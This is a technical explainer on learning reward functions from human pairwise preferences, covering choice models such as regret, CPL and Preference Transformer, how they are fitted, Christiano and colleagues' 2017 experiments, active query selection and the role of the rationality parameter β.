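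The bonus slightly changes what counts as regret. In a corridor with only one action, that action has probability 1 and scores 0. At a crossroads with two equally good actions, each has probability 0.5 and scores −0.69 when α is 1. A segment with two such crossroads scores −1.39, so CPL predicts that people will prefer two steps in the corridor over it 80% of the time. Under Knox and colleagues' definition, both segments have a regret of 0, so people are predicted to choose each one half the time. It's hard to see why a viewer would care how many good alternatives the agent had, though the effect fades as α gets smaller.

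CPL also requires knowing how much the person discounts later rewards. Hejna and colleagues list this as a limitation because a discount factor would be difficult to explain to the people giving the answers. They show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train chatbots without a separate reward function, is the special case of CPL in which segments last one step and start in the same state.

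The later paper *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses the same score, but in a setting that penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

### The agent behind the segment

Advantages measure what an action loses if the agent behaves perfectly afterwards. Real agents usually don't. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that regret should also reflect the policy that produced the segment, and they distinguish between two scores for a step:

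- **Optimal advantage:** Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which assumes that the agent acts perfectly after taking action a.
- **Negative regret:** Q^π(s, a) − V*(s), which assumes that the agent continues with its own policy, π.

Suppose two agents both walk from five steps away from the goal to three steps away. One would then go straight to the goal, and the other would wander for six extra steps first. If we leave out the bonus for varied behaviour, the optimal advantages are 0 in both segments. Cho and colleagues' regret is 0 for the first agent. For the second, it is 6 at each step and 12 for the segment, because the sum counts the same six extra steps twice.

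Cho and colleagues worry mainly about data that mixes segments from good and bad agents. A learner that assumes a perfect agent produced every segment may attribute a bad result to chance in the environment when the agent's policy caused it. They call this problem likelihood mismatch and address it by storing a label with each segment that identifies the policy behind it. If all the segments are assumed to come from a perfect agent, the method reduces to CPL.

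They tested it on six simulated robot tasks, including a version in which the data came from agents with success rates of 20% and 50%. With one comparison per segment, their method beat CPL on all six tasks. On bin picking, for example, the trained robots succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 18% for CPL. When the policy is unknown, they treat each segment as if it came from an agent that always takes the recorded actions. This reduced performance slightly when the data came from agents of similar skill, but much more when the agents' skill levels were mixed.

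These results concern learning from labels simulated from estimates of regret. The score is harder to defend as a description of how people choose. The two agents in the walking example produce identical clips, so to use it, a viewer would need to know which agent they were watching, how it would behave later, and what a perfect agent would do.

### Do people know what optimal behaviour looks like?

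Even the simpler regret score assumes that the person can recognise good decisions, which requires some idea of how the environment works and what else the agent could have done. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic when people have little experience of the task, and compare it to the assumption in imitation learning that people can demonstrate nearly optimal behaviour. For their study they chose a delivery game in which bad moves were easy to spot but the best move was often hard to find, and regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

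Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) argue in *SP3O* that people can't meaningfully estimate an action's advantage if they don't know the optimal policy, and that in complicated environments they may not understand the consequences of actions well enough to try.

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. Small, random misjudgements look like ordinary noise, which a lower β can account for. But suppose the goal is 12 steps away by road and only 6 steps away through a tunnel, whose entrance is in the opposite direction. In segment A the agent takes two steps along the road, and in B it takes two steps towards the tunnel. From the end of A, the quickest route is to turn back and use the tunnel, which takes 8 steps. A therefore has a regret of 4 and B has a regret of 0, so the model predicts that people will choose B 98% of the time.

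A viewer who doesn't know about the tunnel thinks that B is walking away from the goal. They judge the regrets to be 0 for A and 4 for B, so they choose A 98% of the time. Lowering β can bring the regret model's predicted probability of choosing B down to 50%, but never below it. Partial return predicts 50% without this adjustment, so it is more accurate in this case. We could instead calculate regret from what the person believes about the environment, but then we would have to learn their beliefs as well as their reward function.

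### Guessing what the agent will do next

Assmus and colleagues propose a score between partial return and regret. They assume that a person watching an agent can roughly predict how well it will do if it carries on in the same way:

S = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ⁻¹Q̂(sₙ, aₙ)

The first terms are the discounted rewards of every step except the last. Q̂ is the person's estimate of the total reward from the last action onwards under the agent's current policy, and it can be wrong by up to some fixed amount. The person doesn't need to know the best possible behaviour, so a tunnel they don't know about matters only if this agent is likely to use it.

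The formula differs from regret both in the knowledge it requires and in omitting the value of the starting state. The table shows three pairs of two-step walks, where each step has a reward of −1. It assumes β = 1, no discounting, and a viewer who correctly expects the agent to head straight for the goal after the clip.

| Distance from the goal in A | Distance from the goal in B | Partial return | Regret | SP3O score |
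|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 5 to 7 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6 to 4 | 4 to 6 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 10 to 8 | 1 to 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.007 |

The last three columns give the probability of choosing A, the agent that moves towards the goal. The second pair resembles an example from Assmus and colleagues, in which both agents are equally far from the goal on average and people prefer the one getting closer. In the third pair, the SP3O score strongly favours an agent that started next to the goal and walked away from it, only because that agent still ends closer. A person who judges decisions would choose A. This problem doesn't arise if both segments start in the same state.

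In a longer clip, discounting gives less weight to the person's guess about what happens after the clip ends, so errors in that guess do less harm. But longer clips leave time for fewer comparisons. In tests with a simulated running robot, Assmus and colleagues found that the best clip length increased with the total number of steps they could show. They simulated the answers and replaced the person's guess with the rewards the agent went on to collect, so the tests can't be used to judge whether people make such guesses or how accurate they are.

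### Memorable moments

All the scores so far add up the steps by a fixed rule. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, doubt that people do this. They cite psychological research on how strongly people react to remarkable moments, and they point out that someone watching a video may judge a later event differently because of an earlier one. Their score is

S = w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + wₙr̂ₙ

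Each reward r̂ₜ can depend on everything in the segment up to step t, and its weight wₜ can also depend on what happens later. The weights add up to 1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns the rewards and weights from people's choices. If the weights are equal and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the score is the average reward. For segments of equal length, this average is the partial return divided by a constant.

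Suppose a robot earns rewards of 1, 1, −2 and 1, where the −2 is a fall, and another robot stands still and earns 0 throughout. The first robot's partial return is 1 and the second's is 0, so people should choose the first 73% of the time. If the fall gets a weight of 0.7 and the other steps get 0.1 each, the first robot's score is −1.1, and people should choose the second 75% of the time.

Kim and colleagues, who are familiar with robotics, gave the labels themselves. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, the learned weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. They also used 300 answers to train the Hopper to do a double backflip in one jump. A reward based only on the current state and action failed at this, because the current state doesn't record how many times the robot has already rotated.

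This score requires only that the person remembers the clip. It makes no explicit assumption about the future, but a learned reward can still reflect what comes next. In the maze, for example, the reward rose as the robot approached the goal. The weights describe the viewer rather than the task, and Kim and colleagues left them out when they trained the robots on the rewards.

Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with Preference Transformer on four sets of human answers about simulated walking and hopping robots. Robots trained with the two methods did about equally well on two sets. Those trained with CPL did clearly better on the third (109 points against 87), and those trained with Preference Transformer did clearly better on the fourth (77 against 48). Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did badly on the fourth set because a single person labelled it using rules planned in advance, which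 may not have matched regret. The two methods also differ in how they train the robot, so the results are only indirect evidence about which score the labellers had in mind.

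## How are the models fitted to recorded choices?

To fit a choice model, a program searches for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. The method is much the same whichever score the model uses, so the examples here use partial return.

### The likelihood and the loss

The likelihood of a candidate reward function is a product with one factor per answer, so it quickly becomes very small as answers accumulate. If a candidate gives every chosen segment a probability of 0.73, its likelihood after 1,000 answers is about 10⁻¹³⁶.

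Programs therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They also change the sign, so that a better fit gives a lower number:

loss = −Σ [μ_A log P(A over B) + μ_B log P(B over A)]

The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predicted probabilities and the preference label (μ_A, μ_B). For example, the label can be (1, 0) when the person chooses A. The loss is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong choice. If the model gives A a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when they choose B. If the model gives A a probability of 0.99, the two losses are 0.01 and 4.6.

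### How one answer moves the estimate

Let d be the score difference, S(A) − S(B). If the person chooses A, the loss is log(1 + e^(−βd)), and its derivative with respect to d is

−βe^(−βd) / (1 + e^(−βd)) = −β × P(B over A)

Each answer changes d, the score of A minus the score of B, in favor of the chosen trajectory. The change equals the step size times β times the probability that the model gave to the other trajectory. For example, if β = 1 and the model gives A a probability of 0.73, choosing A raises d by 0.27 times the step size, and choosing B lowers it by 0.73 times the step size. An answer to which the model gave a high probability therefore changes d very little. A tie changes d by the step size times β[0.5 − P(A over B)], which moves the two scores closer together.

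The scores depend on the reward function, so the program changes them by adjusting the rewards. Suppose the program is learning one reward for each temperature in the thermostat example, and all the rewards start at 0. Segment A has temperatures of 66, 69, 70 and 71, and segment B has 64, 67, 69 and 70. The person chooses A. Since 69 and 70 appear in both segments, their rewards cancel in the comparison and don't change. With β = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the rewards for 66 and 71 rise by 0.05, and those for 64 and 67 fall by 0.05. The model now gives A a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.50.

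The true reward at 66 degrees is 0 because 66 is outside the target range, but the answer has raised the estimated reward for 66 as much as for 71. One answer can't show which step made A better, so other comparisons have to correct the mistake, for example one between a room at 66 degrees and a room at 70.

For a neural network with weights θ, the same calculation gives

gradient of the loss = −β × P(B over A) × [∇S(A) − ∇S(B)]

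where ∇S is the direction in which changing the weights raises a segment's score fastest. The program moves the weights a small distance against this gradient and repeats the process for many answers.

### Eight choices in ten, and ten in ten

Suppose a person sees the same pair ten times and chooses A eight times. Each choice of A raises the estimated score difference d by β(1 − P), where P is the model's probability for A, and each choice of B lowers it by βP. These changes cancel when 8(1 − P) = 2P, so P = 0.8. The estimated log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.39. Since the log-odds equal βd, the estimate of d is 1.39 if β is 1, or 0.28 if β is 5.

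Ten answers leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of the log-odds is about √(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.79, which gives a 95% range from −0.16 to 2.94. This corresponds to a probability of choosing A between 46% and 95%.

If the person chooses A all ten times, the maximum likelihood estimate of d is infinite, because the probability of ten A's keeps rising towards 1 as d increases, without reaching it. That probability is 0.04 when the log-odds are 1, 0.62 when they are 3 and 0.94 when they are 5.

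This happens easily when each pair appears only once, since one choice out of one has the same problem as ten out of ten. Sharing one reward function across all the pairs helps only if some answers conflict with it. If the function gives the chosen trajectory the higher reward in every pair, each doubling of its rewards makes every answer more probable. A large neural network can often find such a function for a small dataset, even when some of the answers are mistakes.

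### Priors, regularisation and early stopping

A prior is a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before anyone has answered. Suppose the prior for the log-odds is a normal curve centred on 0. The program then maximises the likelihood multiplied by the prior, so it selects a very large value only if the likelihood is high enough to outweigh that value's low prior probability. The table shows the estimated log-odds, with the probability of choosing A in brackets.

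| Answers | No prior | Prior with standard deviation 2 | Prior with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen 8 times in 10 | 1.39 (0.80) | 1.21 (0.77) | 0.90 (0.71) |
| A chosen 10 times in 10 | infinite (1) | 2.65 (0.93) | 1.63 (0.84) |

The narrower prior pulls both estimates further towards 0. Its effect is large with only ten answers, but would be much smaller with 1,000.

Regularisation means adding a penalty to the loss for extreme values. The most common kind, ℓ2 regularisation, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which has the same effect as a normal prior centred on 0. Dropout, another method, switches off random parts of a neural network during training, so that its output doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

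Early stopping limits how long the log-odds can grow towards infinity. If all ten recorded choices favour the same trajectory, and the log-odds start at 0 with β = 1 and a step size of 0.1, they reach 2.3 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. Researchers usually keep some choices out of the fitting and stop when the loss on those choices begins to rise.

### Fitting a neural reward during reinforcement learning

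Christiano and colleagues combined this kind of fitting with reinforcement learning in 2017. Earlier methods of the same kind handled small discrete tasks, or continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and their rewards were built from hand-coded features. The 2017 experiments used robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and video games with no hand-coded features. Three processes ran at the same time:

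1. The agent acted in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The program cut pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to a person.
3. A neural network learned to predict rewards from all the comparisons so far, and passed its new predictions to the agent.

For the robots, the reward network had two layers of 64 units. For the Atari games, it took in four consecutive screen frames. The program scored segments by partial return and fitted the network with the Boltzmann formula and the cross-entropy loss, allowing for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system for chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

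"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" fits an ensemble of three networks to the comparisons. Each network trains on its own sample of them, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. Each network's rewards are rescaled, then averaged with the others'. Each network also has a held-out set of comparisons, and the ℓ2 penalty is adjusted to keep the loss on this set between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A much larger gap would suggest that the network was memorising answers. Some tasks also use dropout.

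The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show people. It considered about ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected those on which the three networks' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons used trajectories from an untrained agent, and the rest arrived at a gradually slower rate as training went on. The agent kept reaching new situations, so the reward network needed new comparisons that covered them. In the Atari games, the reward network trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that older ones would not outweigh them.

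Christiano and colleagues removed clues about the goal. For example, many robot tasks normally end when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn that falling is bad even without a reward. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from comparisons. In the games, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

### What the 2017 experiments found

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Comparisons from people ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. Agents trained with 1,400 answers from the errorless simulated chooser did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before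 a high reward.

On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, people's answers worked better than simulated ones. The instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to help. But each result with human answers came from a single training run, while the results with simulated answers were averaged over five runs. Also, one of the researchers gave the human answers for two of the eight tasks.

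The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where people answered 5,500 comparisons per game. Human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on simulated answers improved a lot but never came that close. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their answers did better than one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm.

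The researchers also trained behaviours that had no existing reward function, and made the comparisons themselves. The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. A two-legged robot called the Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports tests of its method with parts removed. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. In the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing the same number of pairs of clips.

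Answering 5,000 comparisons about an Atari game took about five hours, which would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion depends on how easy it is to get answers. A robot in someone's home, for example, may only be able to ask its owner a few dozen questions.

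### Keeping a distribution over rewards

A second approach, common in robotics, uses far fewer comparisons. It assumes a simpler reward function and tracks which reward functions are still plausible. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a simulated self-driving car, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version in detail.

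In this later version, the score of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features:

S(A) = ω₁Φ₁(A) + ω₂Φ₂(A) + …

The designers choose the features, Φ, and the program learns the weights, ω. For the car, the features are its speed, its heading, its distance from the centre of the lane and its smallest distance to another vehicle. The program starts with a prior over the weights and updates it after each answer using Bayes' rule:

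posterior(ω) ∝ prior(ω) × P(answer 1 given ω) × P(answer 2 given ω) × …

For example, suppose there are two features, speed and distance from other cars, and three candidate sets of weights for the person. Trajectory A scores 2 points higher than B on speed and 1 point lower on distance. Each candidate set has a prior probability of one third, β is 1, and the person chooses A.

| Candidate | Weight on speed | Weight on distance | S(A) − S(B) | P(A over B) | Posterior after choosing A |
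|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes speed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 48% |
| Likes both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 37% |
| Likes distance | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 15% |

To get the last column, we divide each probability of choosing A by the sum of all three. The choice of A makes the third candidate less likely but doesn't eliminate it, since someone who likes distance would still choose A 27% of the time.

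Real weights can take any value, so the program can't list every candidate. Bıyık and colleagues draw samples from the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm starts at some set of weights and proposes a small random change. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability, it moves there. If their probability is 40% as high, it moves with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays where it is. After many steps, it has visited each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities, so it never has to calculate the sum over all possible weights.

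The average of the samples gives an estimate of the weights, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. Bıyık and colleagues also limit the weight vector to a length of at most 1. This rules out infinite estimates, but when β is fixed, it also limits how consistent a person the model can describe. With a uniform prior over these weights, the logistic curve gives a posterior with a single peak, so the sampler can't get stuck on a lower peak, as it could with a neural network, whose posterior can have many.

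The prior can also come from demonstrations. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a goal, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave about the same accuracy as 20 comparisons alone. Three demonstrations worked worse than one. Good demonstrations are hard to produce for this arm, and several poor ones concentrated the prior too strongly on the wrong weights.

### Which pair should come next?

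A program with a choice model can predict how useful an answer will be before asking the question. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the program usually plans only one question ahead.

Sadigh and colleagues choose the pair with the largest expected volume removal. Each answer reduces the posterior weight of every candidate that gave it a low probability, and volume removal is the total weight that the program expects to lose. If p is the probability of choosing A, averaged over the candidates, this amount is

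volume removal = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

A pair's score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p, the predicted probability of one of the two answers, is 0.5, so the rule favours pairs for which both answers seem equally likely. In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best solution under volume removal is to show the person the same trajectory twice. Every candidate then gives each answer a probability of 0.5, which maximizes volume removal even though the answer carries no information. Pairs that are almost identical have nearly the same problem. For example, a car learning how fast to merge might ask whether someone prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. According to the paper, volume removal works in practice because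 the search often misses the best solution and settles on a more useful pair.

The alternative in that paper is information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer given ω)

H is entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain result. The first term measures how unsure the program is about the answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the person's weights. A good question has a high first term and a low second term, so the program can't predict the answer but the person can easily give it.

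The table compares the two rules when there are two equally likely candidates for the person's weights.

| Pair | P(A over B), first candidate | P(A over B), second candidate | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nearly identical clips | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Candidates clearly disagree | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
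| Only the first is sure | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Volume removal gives the first three pairs the same score and ranks the fourth below a pair of identical clips. Information gain ranks the third pair first and gives identical clips the lowest possible value. The ensemble method of Christiano and colleagues also avoids identical clips, because all the networks predict 0.5 for them and so there is no disagreement.

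The program can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If the burden of each question, such as the person's time, is converted into bits, the program stops when no question's information gain exceeds its burden.

Neither information gain nor volume removal guarantees fast learning. The 2019 paper claims to prove that choosing one question at a time by information gain performs nearly as well as the best possible sequence of questions. The 2020 paper withdraws this claim because the proof needs a stronger mathematical property when later questions depend on earlier answers. It adds that the existing guarantee for volume removal reveals little about how well the program learns.

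### Are the questions easier to answer?

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, the self-driving car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets and a robot arm called Fetch. They created 100 simulated choosers per task, each with random weights and errors drawn from the Boltzmann formula. The program learned the weights faster with information gain in all four tasks. The choosers also picked the lower-scoring trajectory less often with information gain, and this difference was especially clear in the early questions.

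Choosing pairs by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. Much of its advantage over volume removal on this measure therefore comes from the unusually hard questions that volume removal selects.

The researchers also tested the rules on people, with 15 participants for the car and the tossing robot and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the car and tossing tasks, they were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the two options in these questions apart. At the end of those two tasks, participants watched one trajectory based on each learned reward and on average preferred the one from information gain.

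The participants' true weights were unknown, so nobody could count their wrong answers. The evidence for fewer wrong answers comes only from simulated choosers, whose errors followed the same formula that the program used to pick the questions. The ratings from real people are better evidence that the questions were easier. But participants ranked the features by importance before answering, to make their choices more consistent, and people who had not done this might find the same questions harder.

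Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as its model of the person. If β is too high, the program will overestimate how easily people can tell trajectories apart. For example, when two trajectories' scores differ by 0.5, a person with β = 1 chooses the higher-scoring one 62% of the time, but using β = 10 would predict more than 99%.

### Sampling neural rewards

Sampling works well for a handful of weights, but even the small network that Christiano and colleagues used for robots has 4,096 weights between its two layers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes PreferenceEKF, which makes it practical to estimate a posterior over the weights of a network this size. The method relies on the idea that a network can learn many tasks by changing its weights in relatively few directions.

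The program first trains the network on eight labelled pairs and records how the weights change. It then finds the 200 directions in which they varied most and describes any new network by 200 numbers, z:

θ = Az + θ*

θ* is the set of weights at the end of the initial training, and A converts the 200 numbers into changes to all the weights. The posterior over z is a normal distribution. Its mean μ is the best estimate, and its covariance matrix Σ describes the uncertainty.

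After each answer, the program updates both with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track things like a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. The new mean is

μ_new = μ + K(y − P)

where y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B, and P is the predicted probability of A. The difference y − P has the same size as in the ordinary gradient, the probability given to the answer not chosen. K, the Kalman gain, makes the step larger in directions where the program is still uncertain. The program then reduces Σ and never needs to look at that answer again. To choose the next question, it draws 100 sets of z from the posterior, converts each one into a reward network and calculates the information gain.

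The filter treats the recorded answer as a measurement with normal noise, which makes it respond weakly to answers that contradict a confident prediction. K contains a factor of P(1 − P), which is close to 0 when the model is confident. For example, suppose the filter estimates a single number with a variance of 1 that shifts the score difference one for one, with β = 1 and the noise variance of 0.07 that Zhou and Biyik use. If the person chooses B, one update moves the estimate by 0.94 when the model gave A a probability of 0.5, but by only 0.14 when it gave A a probability of 0.99. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient would be almost twice as large in the second case as in the first. The filter is therefore less sensitive to careless answers, but it can be slow to correct a confident mistake.

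Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 datasets of simulated robots and mazes, including the Hopper and the Half-Cheetah. Each run used 60 comparisons after the initial eight. The labels came from the Boltzmann formula with β = 7, which made roughly 5 to 15% of them wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted new choices better than an ensemble of five networks and two other methods of estimating uncertainty. It did about as well as a method that samples only the network's last layer, but took 12 minutes instead of 780. It was faster partly because the other methods, as set up in these tests, retrained on all the earlier answers after each new one.

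Choosing questions by information gain instead of at random improved PreferenceEKF slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The ensemble benefited much more from information gain. PreferenceEKF is sensitive to its noise settings. With a wide prior and little assumed noise, its predictions improved for a few questions and then got steadily worse, a sign that it was fitting the latest answers too closely.

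None of the five methods predicted choices well when the labels came from a crowd of real people, and none did better with selected questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik, who designed their method for one person at a time, think this is because the annotators had different preferences, which a posterior with a single peak can't represent.

Agents trained on the rewards that each method had learned from simulated labels performed about equally well, even though the reward networks differed clearly in how well they predicted new choices.

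## What does the rationality parameter measure, and how is it estimated?

The rationality parameter β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards it multiplies. Zhou and Biyik's simulated choosers had β = 7 and one of the choosers in B-Pref has β = 1, but we can't conclude from these values that the first are seven times as reliable as the second.

### Doubling the rewards and halving β

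Since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, we can double the rewards and halve β without changing any probability. For example, scores of 3 and 2 with β = 1 predict the same choices as scores of 6 and 4 with β = 0.5. This is true for every pair of trajectories, so even unlimited choices can't help us distinguish between the two descriptions. More generally, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) state in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that multiplying the rewards by a constant c and dividing β by c leaves the likelihood unchanged. We can fix β and estimate the size of the rewards, or fix the size of the rewards and estimate β, but we can't estimate both from choices alone.

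This is harmless when one person answers one kind of question and the agent only has to maximise the learned reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best behaviour, and the predicted choices also stay the same if the rationality parameter is halved.

β matters when several people answer, because some choose less consistently than others. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same things, but Ana picks A over B 88% of the time and Ben does so 62% of the time. Their log-odds are 2 and 0.5, so Ana's β is four times Ben's, whatever the scale of the rewards. A program that assigns them the same β will give a surprising answer from Ben as much weight as one from Ana.

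Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching a robot off as choices that follow the Boltzmann formula. Someone who switches the robot off, for example, has chosen the trajectory that stops there over the one the robot was about to complete. A program that learns from all these kinds of feedback multiplies their probabilities together, so the ratios between their βs determine how much each kind counts.

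A Bayesian prior on the rewards also makes β matter, because it favours some reward sizes over others. In the earlier example of ten choices of A out of ten, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 gave A a probability of 0.84, assuming β = 1. With the same prior on the score difference and β = 5, the probability is 0.98.

The scale of the rewards also matters if training adds another term to the loss. For example, chatbot developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Suppose the original model gives two replies equal probability, the better one has a reward 1 point higher, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The best trade-off is then to give the better reply 73% of the time. If every reward doubles and the penalty's weight stays the same, the best share rises to 88%.

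### The same β for short and long clips

Even with the rewards fixed, the error rate implied by β = 1 depends on the length of the clips. Suppose the agent in clip A earns 0.1 more reward per step than the agent in clip B. Over 10 steps the partial returns differ by 1, so a person with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time. Over 50 steps they differ by 5, and the same person chooses A 99.3% of the time. If people's accuracy doesn't improve that much with longer clips, a β fitted to 10-step clips will predict far too few errors on 50-step clips. Keeping the probability at 73% for the longer clips would require β = 0.2.

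The number of steps per second has the same effect. At β = 1, with a reward gap of 0.1 per step, the model predicts that a person will choose the higher-reward clip with probability 82% for Christiano and colleagues' robot clips with 15 steps and 99.8% for those with 60, although clips of both kinds last equally long.

Jeon and colleagues interpret β more concretely by deriving the Boltzmann model for a person who accepts choices that fall short of the best reward by some average amount. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. If two options' scores differ by 1, a person with β = 1 loses an average of 0.27 points per choice, and a person with β = 2 loses 0.12. The shortfall is measured in units of reward, so it still depends on the reward's scale.

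### Calibrating β with a known reward

If we already know the reward function that a person is using, β is the only unknown. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use this for calibration. They give a person a reward function, ask for feedback that follows it, and find the β that makes the feedback most probable. For comparisons, this means maximising

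Σ log logistic(β[S(chosen) − S(rejected)])

For example, if the scores differ by 2 in every pair and the person picks the better option in eight pairs out of ten, the log-odds are 1.39 and the estimate of β is 0.69.

Their main test uses a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles. The reward depends on the colours, and its four weights form a vector of length 1, which fixes its scale. They study comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, in which the person watches a planned route and chooses when to halt it. The calibration uses four random reward functions with five answers each. The program then uses five answers about an unknown reward function to infer it from 1,000 candidates.

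With simulated Boltzmann choosers, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one for all three kinds of feedback. Assuming β = 1 gave much worse results when the chooser was very noisy. When the chooser was more reliable than β = 1 implies, the assumption did little harm to the agent's behaviour but made the estimated reward weights less accurate.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

Suppose trajectory A scores 2 points more than trajectory B under the true reward, but the person picks B by mistake. A second candidate reward gives both trajectories the same score, so it predicts either answer with probability 0.5. The table shows how strongly the mistake favours the second candidate over the true reward, and how many correct answers to similar questions are needed to offset it.

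| Assumed β | Probability of the mistake under the true reward | Odds in favour of the rival | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 4.2 to 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 11,000 to 1 | 14 |

A correct answer can favour the true reward over its rival by at most 2 to 1 here, because the rival gives that answer a probability of 0.5. There is no limit on how strongly a wrong answer can favour the rival. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the true reward after a wrong choice falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also show that the posterior concentrates on fewer reward functions, so the program's estimate becomes less accurate even as its uncertainty shrinks.

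They conclude that assuming too low a β is safer than assuming too high a one, partly because they claim that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate for any assumed β. That isn't true in general. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and A is better than B by 1 on the first feature and equal on the second. At β = 1, the true weights give A a probability of 0.65, but weights of 1 and 0 give it 0.73, so they fit the correct answer better. The simulations therefore support the advice better than this proof does, but they cover only small grids and a simple driving simulator.

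### People whose errors are not random

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases that no value of β describes exactly. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, "extremal" people paid most attention to the most intense moments, and optimistic or pessimistic people misjudged how likely good outcomes were.

For demonstrations, a fitted β still worked better than β = 1 with the first two biases. With both biases at once, an agent trained on the reward inferred with the fitted β lost 11% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. The loss was 37% with β = 1 and 5% with a program that was given the biases. Fitting β also helped substantially with myopic comparisons, but only slightly with myopic emergency stops.

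Calibrating β didn't help when the demonstrator was optimistic. The best β varied a lot from one reward function to another, so a calibrated value didn't carry over. When the bias was strong, all the candidate rewards also explained the behaviour about equally badly, and the right one couldn't be identified with any value of β.

### Which kind of feedback is most informative?

Ghosal and colleagues calculated the information gain of the best question for each kind of feedback, using the same β for all of them. Demonstrations gave the most information at high values of β, as we might expect, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories rather than between two. At low values, comparisons gave more information than demonstrations. In a small artificial example they built to explain this, the switch came at around β = 1.

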